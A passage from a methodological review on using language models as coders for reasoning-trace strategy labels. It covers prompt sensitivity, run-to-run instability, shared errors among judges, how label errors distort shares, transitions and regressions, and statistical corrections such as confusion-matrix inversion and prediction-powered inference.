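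| What changed | Versions | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The quality to judge | More likely to succeed, a better idea, better written | 12 to 13 between writing and either of the others |
| The assigned role | Investor, founder, environmental activist | 69 between activist and investor, 85 between activist and founder |
| The wording, with the same intended meaning | Synonyms, nouns in place of verbs, rearranged clauses | 3 for synonyms, up to 28 for rearranged clauses |
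| A named supporter | Famous investor, famous entrepreneur, unknown person | 12 to 13 between the famous names and the unknown one |

The effect of rearranging clauses is more worrying than the larger effects, because the researchers intended the question to stay the same. Camuffo and colleagues attribute the shift of 12 to 13 points to an ambiguous construct, but "better written" and "more likely to succeed" are different questions and should sometimes have different answers. An environmental activist might also reasonably judge a business differently from its founder.

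All these results come from one pair of texts. If the two businesses were closely matched, a small change in the prompt could change many answers, but in a clear case it might change none. An 85-point shift on one borderline pair therefore doesn't mean that a new prompt would change a label's share by 85 points across thousands of segments.

The answer format also affected the model's answers. When GPT-4o-mini was asked whether A was better than B, it almost always answered "No" if the options were yes and no. Its answers moved towards "Yes" when it used a five-point scale or gave a probability. A team that codes traces with eight yes-or-no questions may therefore get different code frequencies from a team that asks the model to choose among eight codes, even if the definitions are identical.

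Li and colleagues compared prompts for labelling reasoning traces and found that a guidebook improves accuracy. Their comparison does not show how much the guidebook changed the share of segments given each code, or how much the results would differ between two equally good versions of the guidebook.

Camuffo and colleagues recommend using three to five wordings of a prompt, about 20 answers to each, and two models when the output is a single label. They also suggest randomizing the order of the options. For a corpus the size of ThinkARM, this would mean tens of millions of labels, so a team would probably do it only on a sample. The results would show how much the wording matters, but averaging them can't correct for a definition that is vague in every wording.

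The evidence for improving the definitions is stronger. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, wrote guidelines for six text-classification tasks in management research and refined them over several rounds of discussion. The refined guidelines raised kappa between models and people by 0.1 to 0.5 compared with guidelines written in one go. Moving the instructions to the system prompt made no statistically significant difference. Cheng and colleagues note that human reference labels also contain errors, so higher agreement doesn't always mean more accurate labels.

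### Missed and merged items in long inputs

Reasoning traces are long enough that a model can lose track of parts of them. When models had to divide a whole trace at once for *ReasoningFlow*, they sometimes returned enormous segments, each of which could hide dozens of checks under a single label.

Missed items are harder to notice than merged ones. If the judge in Roytburg and colleagues' study misses a step that backtracks, its list is one entry shorter but still looks complete. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* shortens long traces before passing them to its judge, so a change of mind in the removed text can't be counted.

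Camuffo and colleagues also warn about the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models give less attention to material in the middle of a long input. It is an open question whether this affects labels on reasoning traces. Even a small effect would bias comparisons between easy and hard problems, because their traces differ in length. For example, a judge that overlooks a third of the backtracking in long traces would record six cases in a long trace with nine, the same number as in a short trace that has six.

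Some of these errors are easy to prevent. When the sentences are numbered, as in ThinkARM, a program can check that the model returns each number once with a label. This check can't show whether the labels are right, so researchers can also compare how often the model's labels match human labels at the beginning, middle and end of traces that people have coded.

### Errors that depend on who wrote the text

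*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), an influential early study, used interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews. The researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two versions of Llama 2 apply 19 of the codes, using detailed definitions and four worked examples for each code.

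All three models assigned most codes too often, especially rare ones. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the experts' labels, but about 3 times as common in ChatGPT's. The models probably had many chances to assign a code wrongly because they checked every answer for each code separately. When a code is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more wrong labels than there are real cases.

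Ashwin and colleagues also found strong evidence that, for many codes, the errors were related to characteristics of the speaker such as refugee status, sex and education. In the experts' labels, refugees were significantly more likely than hosts to express low educational ambitions for their children. ChatGPT's labels showed the opposite difference, but it was not statistically significant. They also showed a significant difference between parents of boys and parents of girls that the experts' labels did not support.

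To address this, the team trained a small classifier for each code on the experts' labels. These classifiers had an average F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for ChatGPT, and showed evidence of bias for only one of the 19 codes. BERT's results on reasoning traces are consistent with this, since training on human labels teaches a classifier roughly how common each code is. But the approach requires hundreds of hand-coded texts. The language models in the comparison are also very old now, and a current model with a good guidebook would probably make fewer errors, so the exact gap is of little use in choosing between the two methods today.

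Camuffo and colleagues' result about famous supporters, obtained with newer models, shows that a name can still influence a judgement about unrelated qualities. They also report, from their review of other research, that a coder with 95% accuracy can badly distort a comparison if its errors are related to the groups being compared.

The models that write reasoning traces have strong habits of style. A coder that relies on the word "wait" to identify checking will overstate it for a model that uses the word constantly and may understate it for one that recalculates without saying so. Neither of the confusion matrices above would reveal this, because every trace in that study came from DeepSeek-R1. A team that compares models therefore needs a separate confusion matrix for each one, and a few hundred hand-labelled sentences per model would be enough to show large differences.

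### Different labels from the same request

A language model can give a different label when given the same request again. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) measured this on reasoning traces in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They changed the internal signals of small models to push them towards wrong answers, then had GPT-5-mini judge whether each resulting trace contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises. They later repeated the judging on 200 of the traces.

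| | Second run: no false premise | Second run: false premise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run: no false premise | 33 | 12 | 45 |
| First run: false premise | 4 | 151 | 155 |
| Total | 37 | 163 | 200 |

The two runs agreed on whether the trace contained a false premise in 184 traces, or 92%. Both runs labelled most traces as containing one, so the agreement expected by chance is 67% and kappa is about 0.76. On the question about the conclusion, the runs agreed on 89.5% of traces, with a kappa of about 0.71. The two answers together place each trace in one of four categories, and only 81.5% of traces stayed in the same category. A taxonomy that combines several judgements will usually be less repeatable than any one of those judgements.

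Twelve traces gained the false-premise label in the second run and four lost it. This imbalance could be due to chance, in which case the variation is noise rather than bias. Consistency figures for individual categories can mislead. Cox and colleagues report 100% consistency for sound reasoning because both traces in that category in the second run had also been there in the first. But the first run had placed five traces there, and three of them moved to other categories.

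These are judgements about the quality of short traces, mostly about a paragraph long, and they may be less stable than labels for function. Model judgements of other text can also vary. When Camuffo and colleagues sent GPT-4o the same question about the two businesses 100 times, the probability it assigned to A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. They report that this range persisted at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

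Taking the most common label from several runs is a good way to reduce random variation between them. If each run departed at random from the model's usual answer on 4% of traces, two runs would agree on about 92%, and a majority vote of five runs would remove nearly all the differences. Voting would not correct errors that the model makes consistently. If GPT-4.1 wrongly labelled a sentence Verify in all five runs, the majority label would also be wrong.

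Companies eventually retire old versions of their models, which makes it impossible to repeat a study exactly. Cheng and colleagues suggest choosing a backup model whose weights are public. On every task they tested where a closed model did best, they found no statistically detectable difference in performance between it and at least one open model.

### Errors that several models share

A vote among several models can correct mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes they share. Suppose three models each mislabel 140 of 1,000 sentences, and 100 of those are the same sentences with the same wrong labels. The vote will keep all 100 shared errors and can correct only each model's other 40.

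Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such overlaps when models chose the better of two responses. They calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts the average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

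The main group had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, and their average correlation was 0.206. The effective number of judges is therefore 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5. This number describes how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate the vote will be.

Better models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their combined vote was right 93.3% of the time, slightly above their average of 92%. On a second benchmark, which covered safety, the average accuracy was 71%, but the vote was right only 68% of the time.

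Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors than models from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among the strongest models, with an average correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Adding five weaker open models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of models, but all eleven voting together were less accurate on the first benchmark than the best three.

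When judges choose between two responses, their errors are more likely to overlap, because two judges who are both wrong must give the same answer. With eight codes, they could choose different wrong codes, and the lack of a majority would at least flag the sentence. But more options don't guarantee that errors will differ. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests smaller models as judges, the best vote of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

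In a task closer to trace coding, *Why This and Not That?* (2026) used models to sort people's written interpretations into categories. The models came from four families to reduce shared bias. Each model's kappa with the human coder was between 0.42 and 0.50, but the closest pair of models reached 0.58. When models agree with one another more than with people, they may share a reading of the codebook that its writers didn't intend.

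Language models can make the same errors because they share a codebook. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a Gemma model and a Llama model confused the same categories when they applied one political-science codebook to the same documents. Both did worst on the residual category, "other". The study treats the shared confusions as a sign of a common source and tests revised codebook entries for "other" and "assassination". Training probably also contributes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialized scoring model. It lists literal reading, unstated conventions and similar training among the possible causes.

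*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recommends examining disagreements between models to improve a codebook, but this misses errors the models share, so human labels are still necessary. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted labels from each of eight datasets to choose among four voting methods, and the procedure selected ordinary majority voting every time. The more elaborate methods therefore offered no advantage there, although the trusted labels still show how reliable the vote is. *JABER* (2026) proposes jointly estimating whether the current label is correct and whether the judges share a bias. Under that approach, five matching labels from similar models don't automatically count as strong evidence.

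All these measurements of shared errors come from text other than reasoning traces. The human and model labels for ThinkARM already exist, so Li and colleagues could use them to count the errors that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 share on reasoning traces.

### Favour towards a model's own family

Camuffo and colleagues also list the risk that a model may prefer text written in the style of its own family. When judging quality, a GPT model might be more lenient towards reasoning from another GPT model. The effect on labels such as Plan or Verify is less clear. A model might recognise checks more easily in a familiar style, or be more willing to read a vague remark as a check.

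None of the results described here show whether language-model coders favour reasoning traces from their own model family. A fair test needs traces and coders from at least two families, along with human labels. Suppose a GPT coder overstates checking by 8 percentage points in GPT traces and 5 in Qwen traces, while a Qwen coder overstates it by 7 and 4 points, respectively. Both coders have the same 3-point gap, so the likely explanation is that the GPT traces are harder to code. Own-family favouritism would be the better explanation if the Qwen coder's errors were larger on Qwen traces.

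Chen and colleagues hid the models' names, but each model's style was still distinctive enough to identify it in most cases. Until someone runs the full comparison, a team that ranks several models would do better to choose a coder from a model family that isn't in the ranking.

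## How labelling errors distort results

A coder's effect on a reported share depends on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the coder labels correctly. The false-positive rate is the share of all other segments that wrongly receive the label. Together they give the share that a study will report:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

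"True" here means the share that the human reference labels would give.

### Verification as GPT-4.1 would count it

In the confusion matrix that Li and colleagues published, GPT-4.1 has a sensitivity of 0.911 for Verify and a false-positive rate of 0.124. If it labelled 1,000 sentences from a model that verifies in 5% of them, it would find about 46 of the 50 Verify sentences but also give the label to about 118 of the other 950, so the measured rate would be 16%. For a model that verifies in 20% of its sentences, the measured rate would be 28%. The second model would appear to verify less than twice as often as the first, when it actually does so four times as often.

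| True share of Verify | Share in GPT-4.1's labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 40% | 44% |
| 60% | 60% |

A model that never checked anything would still appear to verify in 12% of its sentences. False positives inflate the estimate less as the true share of verification sentences rises. Above a true share of about 58%, missed checks outnumber false positives, so the same coder would slightly understate verification.

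Labelling errors distort differences in percentage points less than they distort ratios. If a coder has the same error rates on both models, the errors multiply the true gap by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, here 0.787, so the true gap of 15 points is observed as about 12. Under that condition, "12 points more" is a much safer finding than "1.7 times as often".

### A difference from nothing

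A coder's error rates may differ between models. Suppose models A and B both verify in 10% of their sentences, and the coder correctly labels 91.1% of those sentences for each model. Model B uses "wait" constantly, so the coder's false-positive rate is 15% on its sentences, compared with 5% on model A's. The coder would then label 13.6% of A's sentences and 22.6% of B's as verification.

That 9-point difference comes entirely from the coder's errors, which could also reverse a real difference. If A actually verified in 15% of its sentences and B in 10%, the labels would show 17.9% for A and 22.6% for B.

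ThinkARM gives some idea of how much error rates can vary between studies. On the sentences that Li and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-4.1 had a sensitivity of 0.681 and a false-positive rate of 0.011 for Verify. It therefore understated verification, at 11.0% compared with 14.7% in the human labels, whereas it had overstated it in the earlier study. This shows that researchers can't rely on error rates from another study. Because the codebook and the traces both changed, the comparison doesn't show how much the rates differ between two models under one codebook.

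GPT-5 labelled 16.0% of the same sentences Verify. A study using GPT-5 as its coder would report nearly 50% more verification than one using GPT-4.1, even though the two models' overall kappas are almost identical.

*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trains a classifier on ThinkARM's sentence labels, then uses it to measure the share of tokens in each episode for a comparison of reasoning efficiency. The classifier takes only the current sentence and the previous one as input. If training a model to reason more briefly also changes its style, the classifier's error rates could change too, and this would account for some of the apparent change in behaviour.

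### Errors in transitions

A transition involves two labels, and an error in either makes it wrong. If labels are 86% accurate and errors are independent, both labels are right in 74% of cases (0.86 × 0.86). All three labels in a pattern such as Analyze–Verify–Analyze are right in 64% of cases.

Labelling errors can have a much larger effect on how often the labels change. A trace of 100 sentences in ten blocks of ten, with one code per block and a different code in the next, contains nine changes of label. If 14% of the labels are wrong at random, with the errors spread evenly over the other seven codes, the labels will show about 32 changes. A single wrong label in the middle of a block creates two false changes, one into the wrong code and one out of it. Traces with long, steady passages have the most places for this to happen, so random errors also make them look more like traces that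 switch often.

If the 14 wrong labels instead form two runs of seven, each inside a block, they add only four false changes, and both labels are right in 84% of neighbouring pairs. A run at the edge of a block that carries the next block's code only moves the boundary. Clustered errors therefore leave the number of transitions almost correct, but they can remove whole episodes. For example, a coder that labels an entire ten-sentence check as Implement removes both the move into Verify and the move out of it.

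Clustering also makes errors average out more slowly, because the trace contains two independent mistakes instead of 14. The coder in ThinkARM had access to its earlier labels, so its errors probably cluster to some extent. The human labels cover whole responses, so Li and colleagues could check this by comparing neighbouring pairs of labels.

Errors also affect some transitions more than others. In ThinkARM's reference set, GPT-5 recognised 91% of Explore sentences but only 72% of Monitor sentences. If those errors were independent, it would correctly record about 66% of the moves from Explore to Monitor. It labelled another 12% of Monitor sentences as Verify, so it would record about 11% of these moves as going from Explore to Verify.

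Labelling Monitor sentences as Verify matters because, in ThinkARM's regression, moves from Explore to Monitor predict right answers, whereas moves from Explore to Verify predict wrong ones (a coefficient of −0.45). GPT-5 rarely made the opposite mistake, labelling fewer than 1% of Verify sentences as Monitor. Some of the moves labelled Explore to Verify are therefore probably moves from Explore to Monitor, and should have been counted as a sign of a right answer rather than a wrong one.

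### Labels in a regression

Random errors in a predictor usually make its association with the outcome look weaker, an effect called attenuation. Suppose half of all traces contain a check, and traces with a check reach the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If a coder correctly classifies 90% of the traces of each kind, each labelled group will include some traces that belong in the other. The measured accuracies will then be 68% and 52%, a gap of 16 points instead of 20.

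If only 10% of traces contain a check, half of the coder's positive labels are wrong and the gap falls below 10 points. A study of rare behaviours can therefore find little association between a behaviour and correctness even when the true association is strong.

When the predictor is a number, such as the share of a trace labelled Verify, random error multiplies the slope of a simple linear regression by:

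variance of the true shares ÷ (variance of the true shares + variance of the errors)

If the true shares have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across traces and the errors have a standard deviation of 4, the ratio of true variance to total variance is 36 ÷ (36 + 16), or 0.69. The estimated slope is therefore 31% too small.

When a regression has several predictors, noisy labels for one can exaggerate the association of another. Researchers often regard attenuation as harmless because it makes their findings more cautious, which is reasonable when there is only one predictor. Suppose instead that there are two, checking and trace length. Checking predicts correct answers and longer traces contain more of it, but length has no association of its own. If the labels for checking are noisy and length is measured without error, some of checking's association with correctness will appear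 in the coefficient for length.

Errors related to the outcome are worse, because they can create an association where none exists. Suppose 500 of 1,000 right traces and 500 of 1,000 wrong ones contain a check. If a coder has no false positives but finds 95% of the checks in right traces and only 75% in wrong ones, it labels 475 right traces and 375 wrong ones. Traces with the label are then right 56% of the time and those without it 46%, although checks are equally common in both groups.

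Coders could easily make such errors. Traces that end in wrong answers are often longer, and a model labelling them may overlook more. A coder that notices a wrong answer may also be less willing to label the passage before it as a check. The coders in the study by Huang and colleagues didn't know which traces had led to correct answers, which guards against this bias. In ThinkARM, GPT-5 received the whole response, including the answer, and could sometimes have worked out whether the answer was correct.

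### Accurate labels and bad estimates

Yang and Wang (2026) simulated both kinds of error in *Benchmark Illusion*. They generated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the chance of an adverse event, with a true effect of 1.0 in log-odds. Three simulated coders labelled whether each record mentioned the event, and a logistic regression estimated the drug's effect from each coder's labels.

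| Coder | Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverses any label with a probability of 15% | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| 2 | Misses 25% of events among patients on the drug, 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| 3 | Misses 3% of events among patients on the drug, 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder's estimate was closer to the truth than coder 2's, and slightly closer than coder 3's. Coders 2 and 3 are almost equally accurate, but coder 2's estimate misses most of the drug's effect, while coder 3's overstates it by 43%.

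Coder 1's errors are random, but they still distort the result, as the formula for observed shares shows. Reversing 15% of labels gives a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.15, so any difference between the groups shrinks to 70% of its size. On the log-odds scale, the effect falls further, to 0.62. Yang and Wang give the general condition for avoiding such distortion in a linear regression with the label as its outcome: the average error must be zero for every combination of predictor values. Coder 1 does not meet this condition because a group with more events has more "yes" labels that can be reversed to "no".

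In a study of reasoning traces, the drug could correspond to a new training method and the event to a backtrack. The simulation shows that high accuracy doesn't rule out serious bias. It can't show how often such errors occur, because Yang and Wang chose the error rates themselves.

### Replacing human labels in published studies

To see what happens with real labels, Yang and Wang repeated two published analyses with labels from eight language models. The first analysis was of a trial of a literacy programme for 5,494 American first- and second-graders. It used essay scores from trained people and estimated that the programme had an effect of 0.44 on argumentative writing in social studies. When the models scored the essays, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35.

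Gpt-oss-120B agreed best with the human scores (correlation 0.73), but another model's scores came closer to the human result. Gpt-oss-120B's scores gave a fairly modest effect, while Gemma-3-27B's, with a correlation of 0.65, gave the largest effect of the eight models.

The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. With crowd workers' labels, the difference was about 0.24 in favour of good news. Labels from two of the eight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, reversed its sign. Gemma-3-27B disagreed on half of the news items with gpt-oss-120B, whose labels supported the original finding. So much disagreement may be partly due to the definition of "attributed to officials", and the crowd workers' labels are not necessarily right either.

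Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 labelling tasks from existing social-science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left- or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts using five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example in Conservative manifestos than in Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one drawn from the human labels.

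| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice of label | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover hypotheses for which they showed one. The overall risk weights the two kinds of hypothesis equally.

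In the last row, purely random labels rarely produced a false difference, but GPT-4o's labels did so in about a quarter of cases. This suggests the models' errors were often related to the groups, as with coders 2 and 3 in the simulation. Some of the "false" differences may be real ones that narrowly missed significance with the human labels, since Baumann and colleagues treated every non-significant result as no difference. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the significance threshold.

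More accurate labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion, but only somewhat. On one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion in half of the tests. Agreement among the human coders did not predict the risk at all. That finding deserves less weight because the team had, where possible, removed texts the coders disagreed on, which left little variation in agreement to study.

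Baumann and colleagues also examined how often a dishonest researcher could get a false positive by choosing among the models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. Even with only the seven best models, this happened for 70% of them. An honest researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the clearest result runs a similar risk.

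This study's exact percentages don't apply to labelling reasoning traces with current models. None of its tasks involved reasoning traces, and newer models, which would probably make fewer errors, have replaced most of the ones it used. But its typical test has the same form as a comparison of how often two models backtrack, so the same mechanism could affect that comparison.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

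The simplest correction solves the formula for the true share:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The steps are:

1. Have people label a sample of segments without seeing the model's labels.
2. Calculate the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate for the code.
3. Take the code's share in the model's labels for the whole corpus and put all three numbers into the formula.

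For GPT-4.1 and an observed share of 28.1%, this gives (0.281 − 0.124) ÷ 0.787, or 20%. With several codes, the confusion matrix provides one equation for each code, and "inverting" the matrix means solving these equations together to find all the true shares.

The method assumes that the error rates in the human-labelled sample also apply to the rest of the corpus. If they don't, the formula can give an impossible result. For example, correcting GPT-4.1's 11.0% in ThinkARM with its error rates from the earlier study gives a true share of −2%, whereas using ThinkARM's own rates gives 14.7%, the human figure. A negative share is obviously wrong, but slightly wrong rates would give a plausible number with no sign of the error.

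The correction also makes an estimate less precise. GPT-4.1's false-positive rate was measured on about 740 human-labelled sentences that are not Verify, so it is uncertain by about 2.4 points in either direction. If the true share is 5%, that uncertainty alone could put the corrected estimate anywhere from roughly 2% to 8%. The correction divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false-positive rate, which magnifies every uncertainty. The factor is 1.3 for GPT-4.1, but it would be 3.3 for a coder with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.3.

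Transitions are harder to correct in this way. If errors are independent, one can use the matrix twice, once for each end of the transition, but this gives the wrong answer if errors cluster. It is safer to have people label neighbouring pairs of segments and treat each kind of pair as its own code, although this requires many more human labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It uses the model's labels for the whole corpus and measures their error on a random sample that humans have also labelled.

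Suppose a corpus has 10,000 sentences from one model, and the language-model coder labels 2,800 of them Verify. A person then labels 500 sentences chosen at random (the counts are invented but match GPT-4.1's error rates):

| | Model: Verify | Model: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: Verify | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Person: other | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 141 | 359 | 500 |

The calculation is short:

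1. The model's share for the whole corpus is 28.0%.
2. In the sample, the person used Verify 41 times fewer than the model did, which is 8.2% of 500.
3. The corrected share is 28.0 − 8.2 = 19.8%.

The human labels alone give an estimate of 20.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.5% to 23.5%. Adding the model's 10,000 labels narrows the interval to about 16.9% to 22.7%, roughly as much as having the person label another 220 sentences would. This gain is modest for a coder that would count as reliable in many papers.

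This method doesn't require the errors to be random or independent of anything else. The sample is random, so on average the gap between the two sets of labels is the same in the sample as in the whole corpus, whatever causes it. To compare two models, a team draws a random sample of each model's traces and corrects each share separately. If the coder overstates the share of checking by 4 points for one model and 12 for the other, the corrections remove the false difference.

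For a rare code, the simple version may give a corrected share that is no more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. This happens with a coder as accurate as those in the earlier backtracking example, who were right about 98% of segments when 2% contained the behaviour.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami and colleagues developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, which uses the human-labelled sample to estimate how much a model's label should count. In the table above, people agreed with only 91 of the model's 141 Verify labels, so a Verify label should count as about 0.65 of a check rather than a whole one.

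Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, describe both methods with one formula. For a segment that a person has labelled, it is:

corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of selection

The human label is 1 if the code applies and 0 if it doesn't. For all other segments, the corrected value is just the prediction. Prediction-powered inference, in its direct form, uses the model's label as the prediction. Design-based supervised learning proceeds as follows:

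1. Choose segments for human labelling at random, with known probabilities. These need not be equal, so a team can include more of the segments that the model labelled as backtracking.
2. Divide the human-labelled segments into several parts. For each part, use the others to fit a small statistical model that predicts the human label from the language model's label and from facts such as which model wrote the trace. This avoids testing a prediction on the same label that produced it.
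3. Calculate the corrected value of every segment.
4. Average these values to get a share, or use them as the outcome in a regression.

The corrected values make no sense as labels for single sentences. In the example, each sentence had a 5% chance of selection, so the direct method gives a check that the model missed a value of 20 and a false check a value of −19. The corrected values again average 19.8% over all 10,000 sentences. A team can't simply use such large values as predictors in a regression, because a regression multiplies and squares its predictors. The team has to apply the correction to those products and squares instead.

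Learning the predictions would reduce the standard error in the example from about 1.5 points to 1.3. For the rare backtracking code, it would make the estimate as precise as one based on nearly twice as many human labels, provided the sample contained enough cases to learn from.

Baumann and colleagues explain that the method stays valid however the model's labels are biased, provided every segment has a known, nonzero probability of selection. Convenience samples don't meet this requirement. If people label only short traces, long traces have no chance of selection, so the sample can't be used to measure the coder's errors on them. Li and colleagues chose nine problems to represent the range of topics in ThinkARM, so their human labels are suitable for comparing coders but don't strictly meet the requirement.

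Labelling randomly selected sentences from reasoning traces is also slow, because a person may have to read several pages before a sentence to label it. Selecting whole traces at random lets them label more sentences for the same amount of reading, but gives a wider confidence interval for the same number of labels.

### What the corrections cost in practice

Wang and Li compared the methods on datasets with complete human labels. They repeatedly sampled those labels, estimated differences between groups of texts, and measured how far the estimates were from the result from all the human labels. Two of their datasets are online comments labelled for hate speech and protest reports labelled by type. The table gives the typical error in percentage points when each language-model label is a single category.

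| Dataset | Coder | No correction | Direct correction | Learned correction | Human sample only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Hate speech | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Hate speech | Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Protests | GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Protests | Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 5.2 |
| Protests | Qwen3-32B | 3.4 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

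Direct correction made the estimates worse in every row. It removes the bias caused by the model's errors but adds random variation from a small human sample (300 comments or 450 reports). When the bias is small, the correction adds more error than it removes. Learned correction gave better estimates than the human sample alone every time, but often worse ones than the uncorrected labels.

Correction is still worthwhile because researchers usually can't tell in advance whether their coder's bias will be small, as Qwen3-32B's was on hate speech, or large. Uncorrected confidence intervals also ignore this bias, so they may be narrow yet miss the true value. Enlarging the human-labelled sample steadily reduces the error of a corrected estimate but doesn't improve an uncorrected one.

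Wang and Li asked each model for the probability of every category and used those probabilities instead of a single label. This reduced the error of direct correction by 3% to 21% and of learned correction by 1% to 4%.

In tests by Baumann and colleagues, analyses that combined human and model labels without correction found a false difference 30% to 38% of the time. One correction method, related to prediction-powered inference, reduced this to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, corrected analyses missed real differences much more often, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only the human labels gave the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%.

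This result is less favourable to learned correction than Wang and Li's. They used newer models and measured the size of errors rather than counting wrong conclusions about statistical significance, and either could explain the difference. For a question about one common code, a team that can afford 1,000 human labels should at least consider using only those.

### When the human labels are wrong

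These corrections all bring the results closer to what the human coders would have reported for the whole corpus, but they cannot fix errors in the human labels. Cheng and colleagues point out that nobody observes the true labels directly.

The formula for observed shares also applies to human coders. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 5% of sentences, and human coders find 90% of the cases but wrongly add the label to 5% of the other sentences. They would therefore label about 9% of sentences. Correcting the model's labels to match the human ones perfectly would also give about 9%, and a larger human sample would reduce the uncertainty around that figure without bringing it closer to 5%.

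When human coders disagree, a team can run the correction separately with each coder's labels. If one coder's labels give 20% verification and the other's give 26%, the 6-point gap reflects uncertainty that neither confidence interval accounts for.

The source of the human labels also affects these corrections. Fang and colleagues list ways to obtain reference labels, including having a strong model propose them and a person verify them. This saves time, but it weakens the corrections if the person tends to accept the model's proposals. In the example with 500 sentences, suppose the person edits the coder's own labels and corrects only half of its mistakes of each kind. The measured gap falls from 8.2 points to about 4.1, and the "corrected" share is 23.9% instead of 19.8%. The interval would also be narrower, because the edited labels differ less from the model's.

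## Which claims a level of agreement supports

Researchers draw at least seven kinds of conclusion from strategy labels, and the same labels can be good enough for one conclusion and useless for another. The table starts with the least demanding kind.

| Claim | Agreement evidence it needs | Error that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour occurs | A person confirms some of the labelled segments | False positives that nobody reads |
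| It is more common in one group | Error rates for that code in each group | Errors that differ between the groups |
| Its share is a given number | Human labels on a random sample, under the definition used in the claim | Errors that don't cancel out, or a different definition |
| Models rank in a given order | Error rates for each model, compared with the gaps between neighbours | A coder that responds to one model's style |
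| One behaviour tends to follow another | Agreement on neighbouring pairs of labels | Scattered errors, or confusion between the codes involved |
| A behaviour helps produce right answers | Similar error rates on right and wrong traces, plus an experiment | Errors related to correctness, or a common cause |
| A label names an internal process | Agreement can't establish this; it takes evidence from outside the text | A coder and a probe that rely on the same wording |

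The order is approximate. If a coder doubles every model's share of verification, all the shares are wrong but the ranking is right.

Kappa doesn't show which errors a coder makes, so no kappa threshold can replace this table. One example is Monitor, the ThinkARM code for pauses and short remarks such as "Hmm". People gave that label to 445 of the reference sentences, and confusion matrices published by Li and colleagues show how three models labelled those sentences.

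| Coder | Kappa for all codes | Monitor labels that match the human label | Human Monitor sentences found | Total labelled Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 82% | 72% | 392 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 79% | 92% | 521 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 92% | 51% | 248 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest kappa of the three models and falls below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.800, but it is the best for collecting examples of monitoring. GPT-4.1 is the best for finding nearly every case, and GPT-5 comes closest to the correct number of cases.

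### Occurrence, comparison and share

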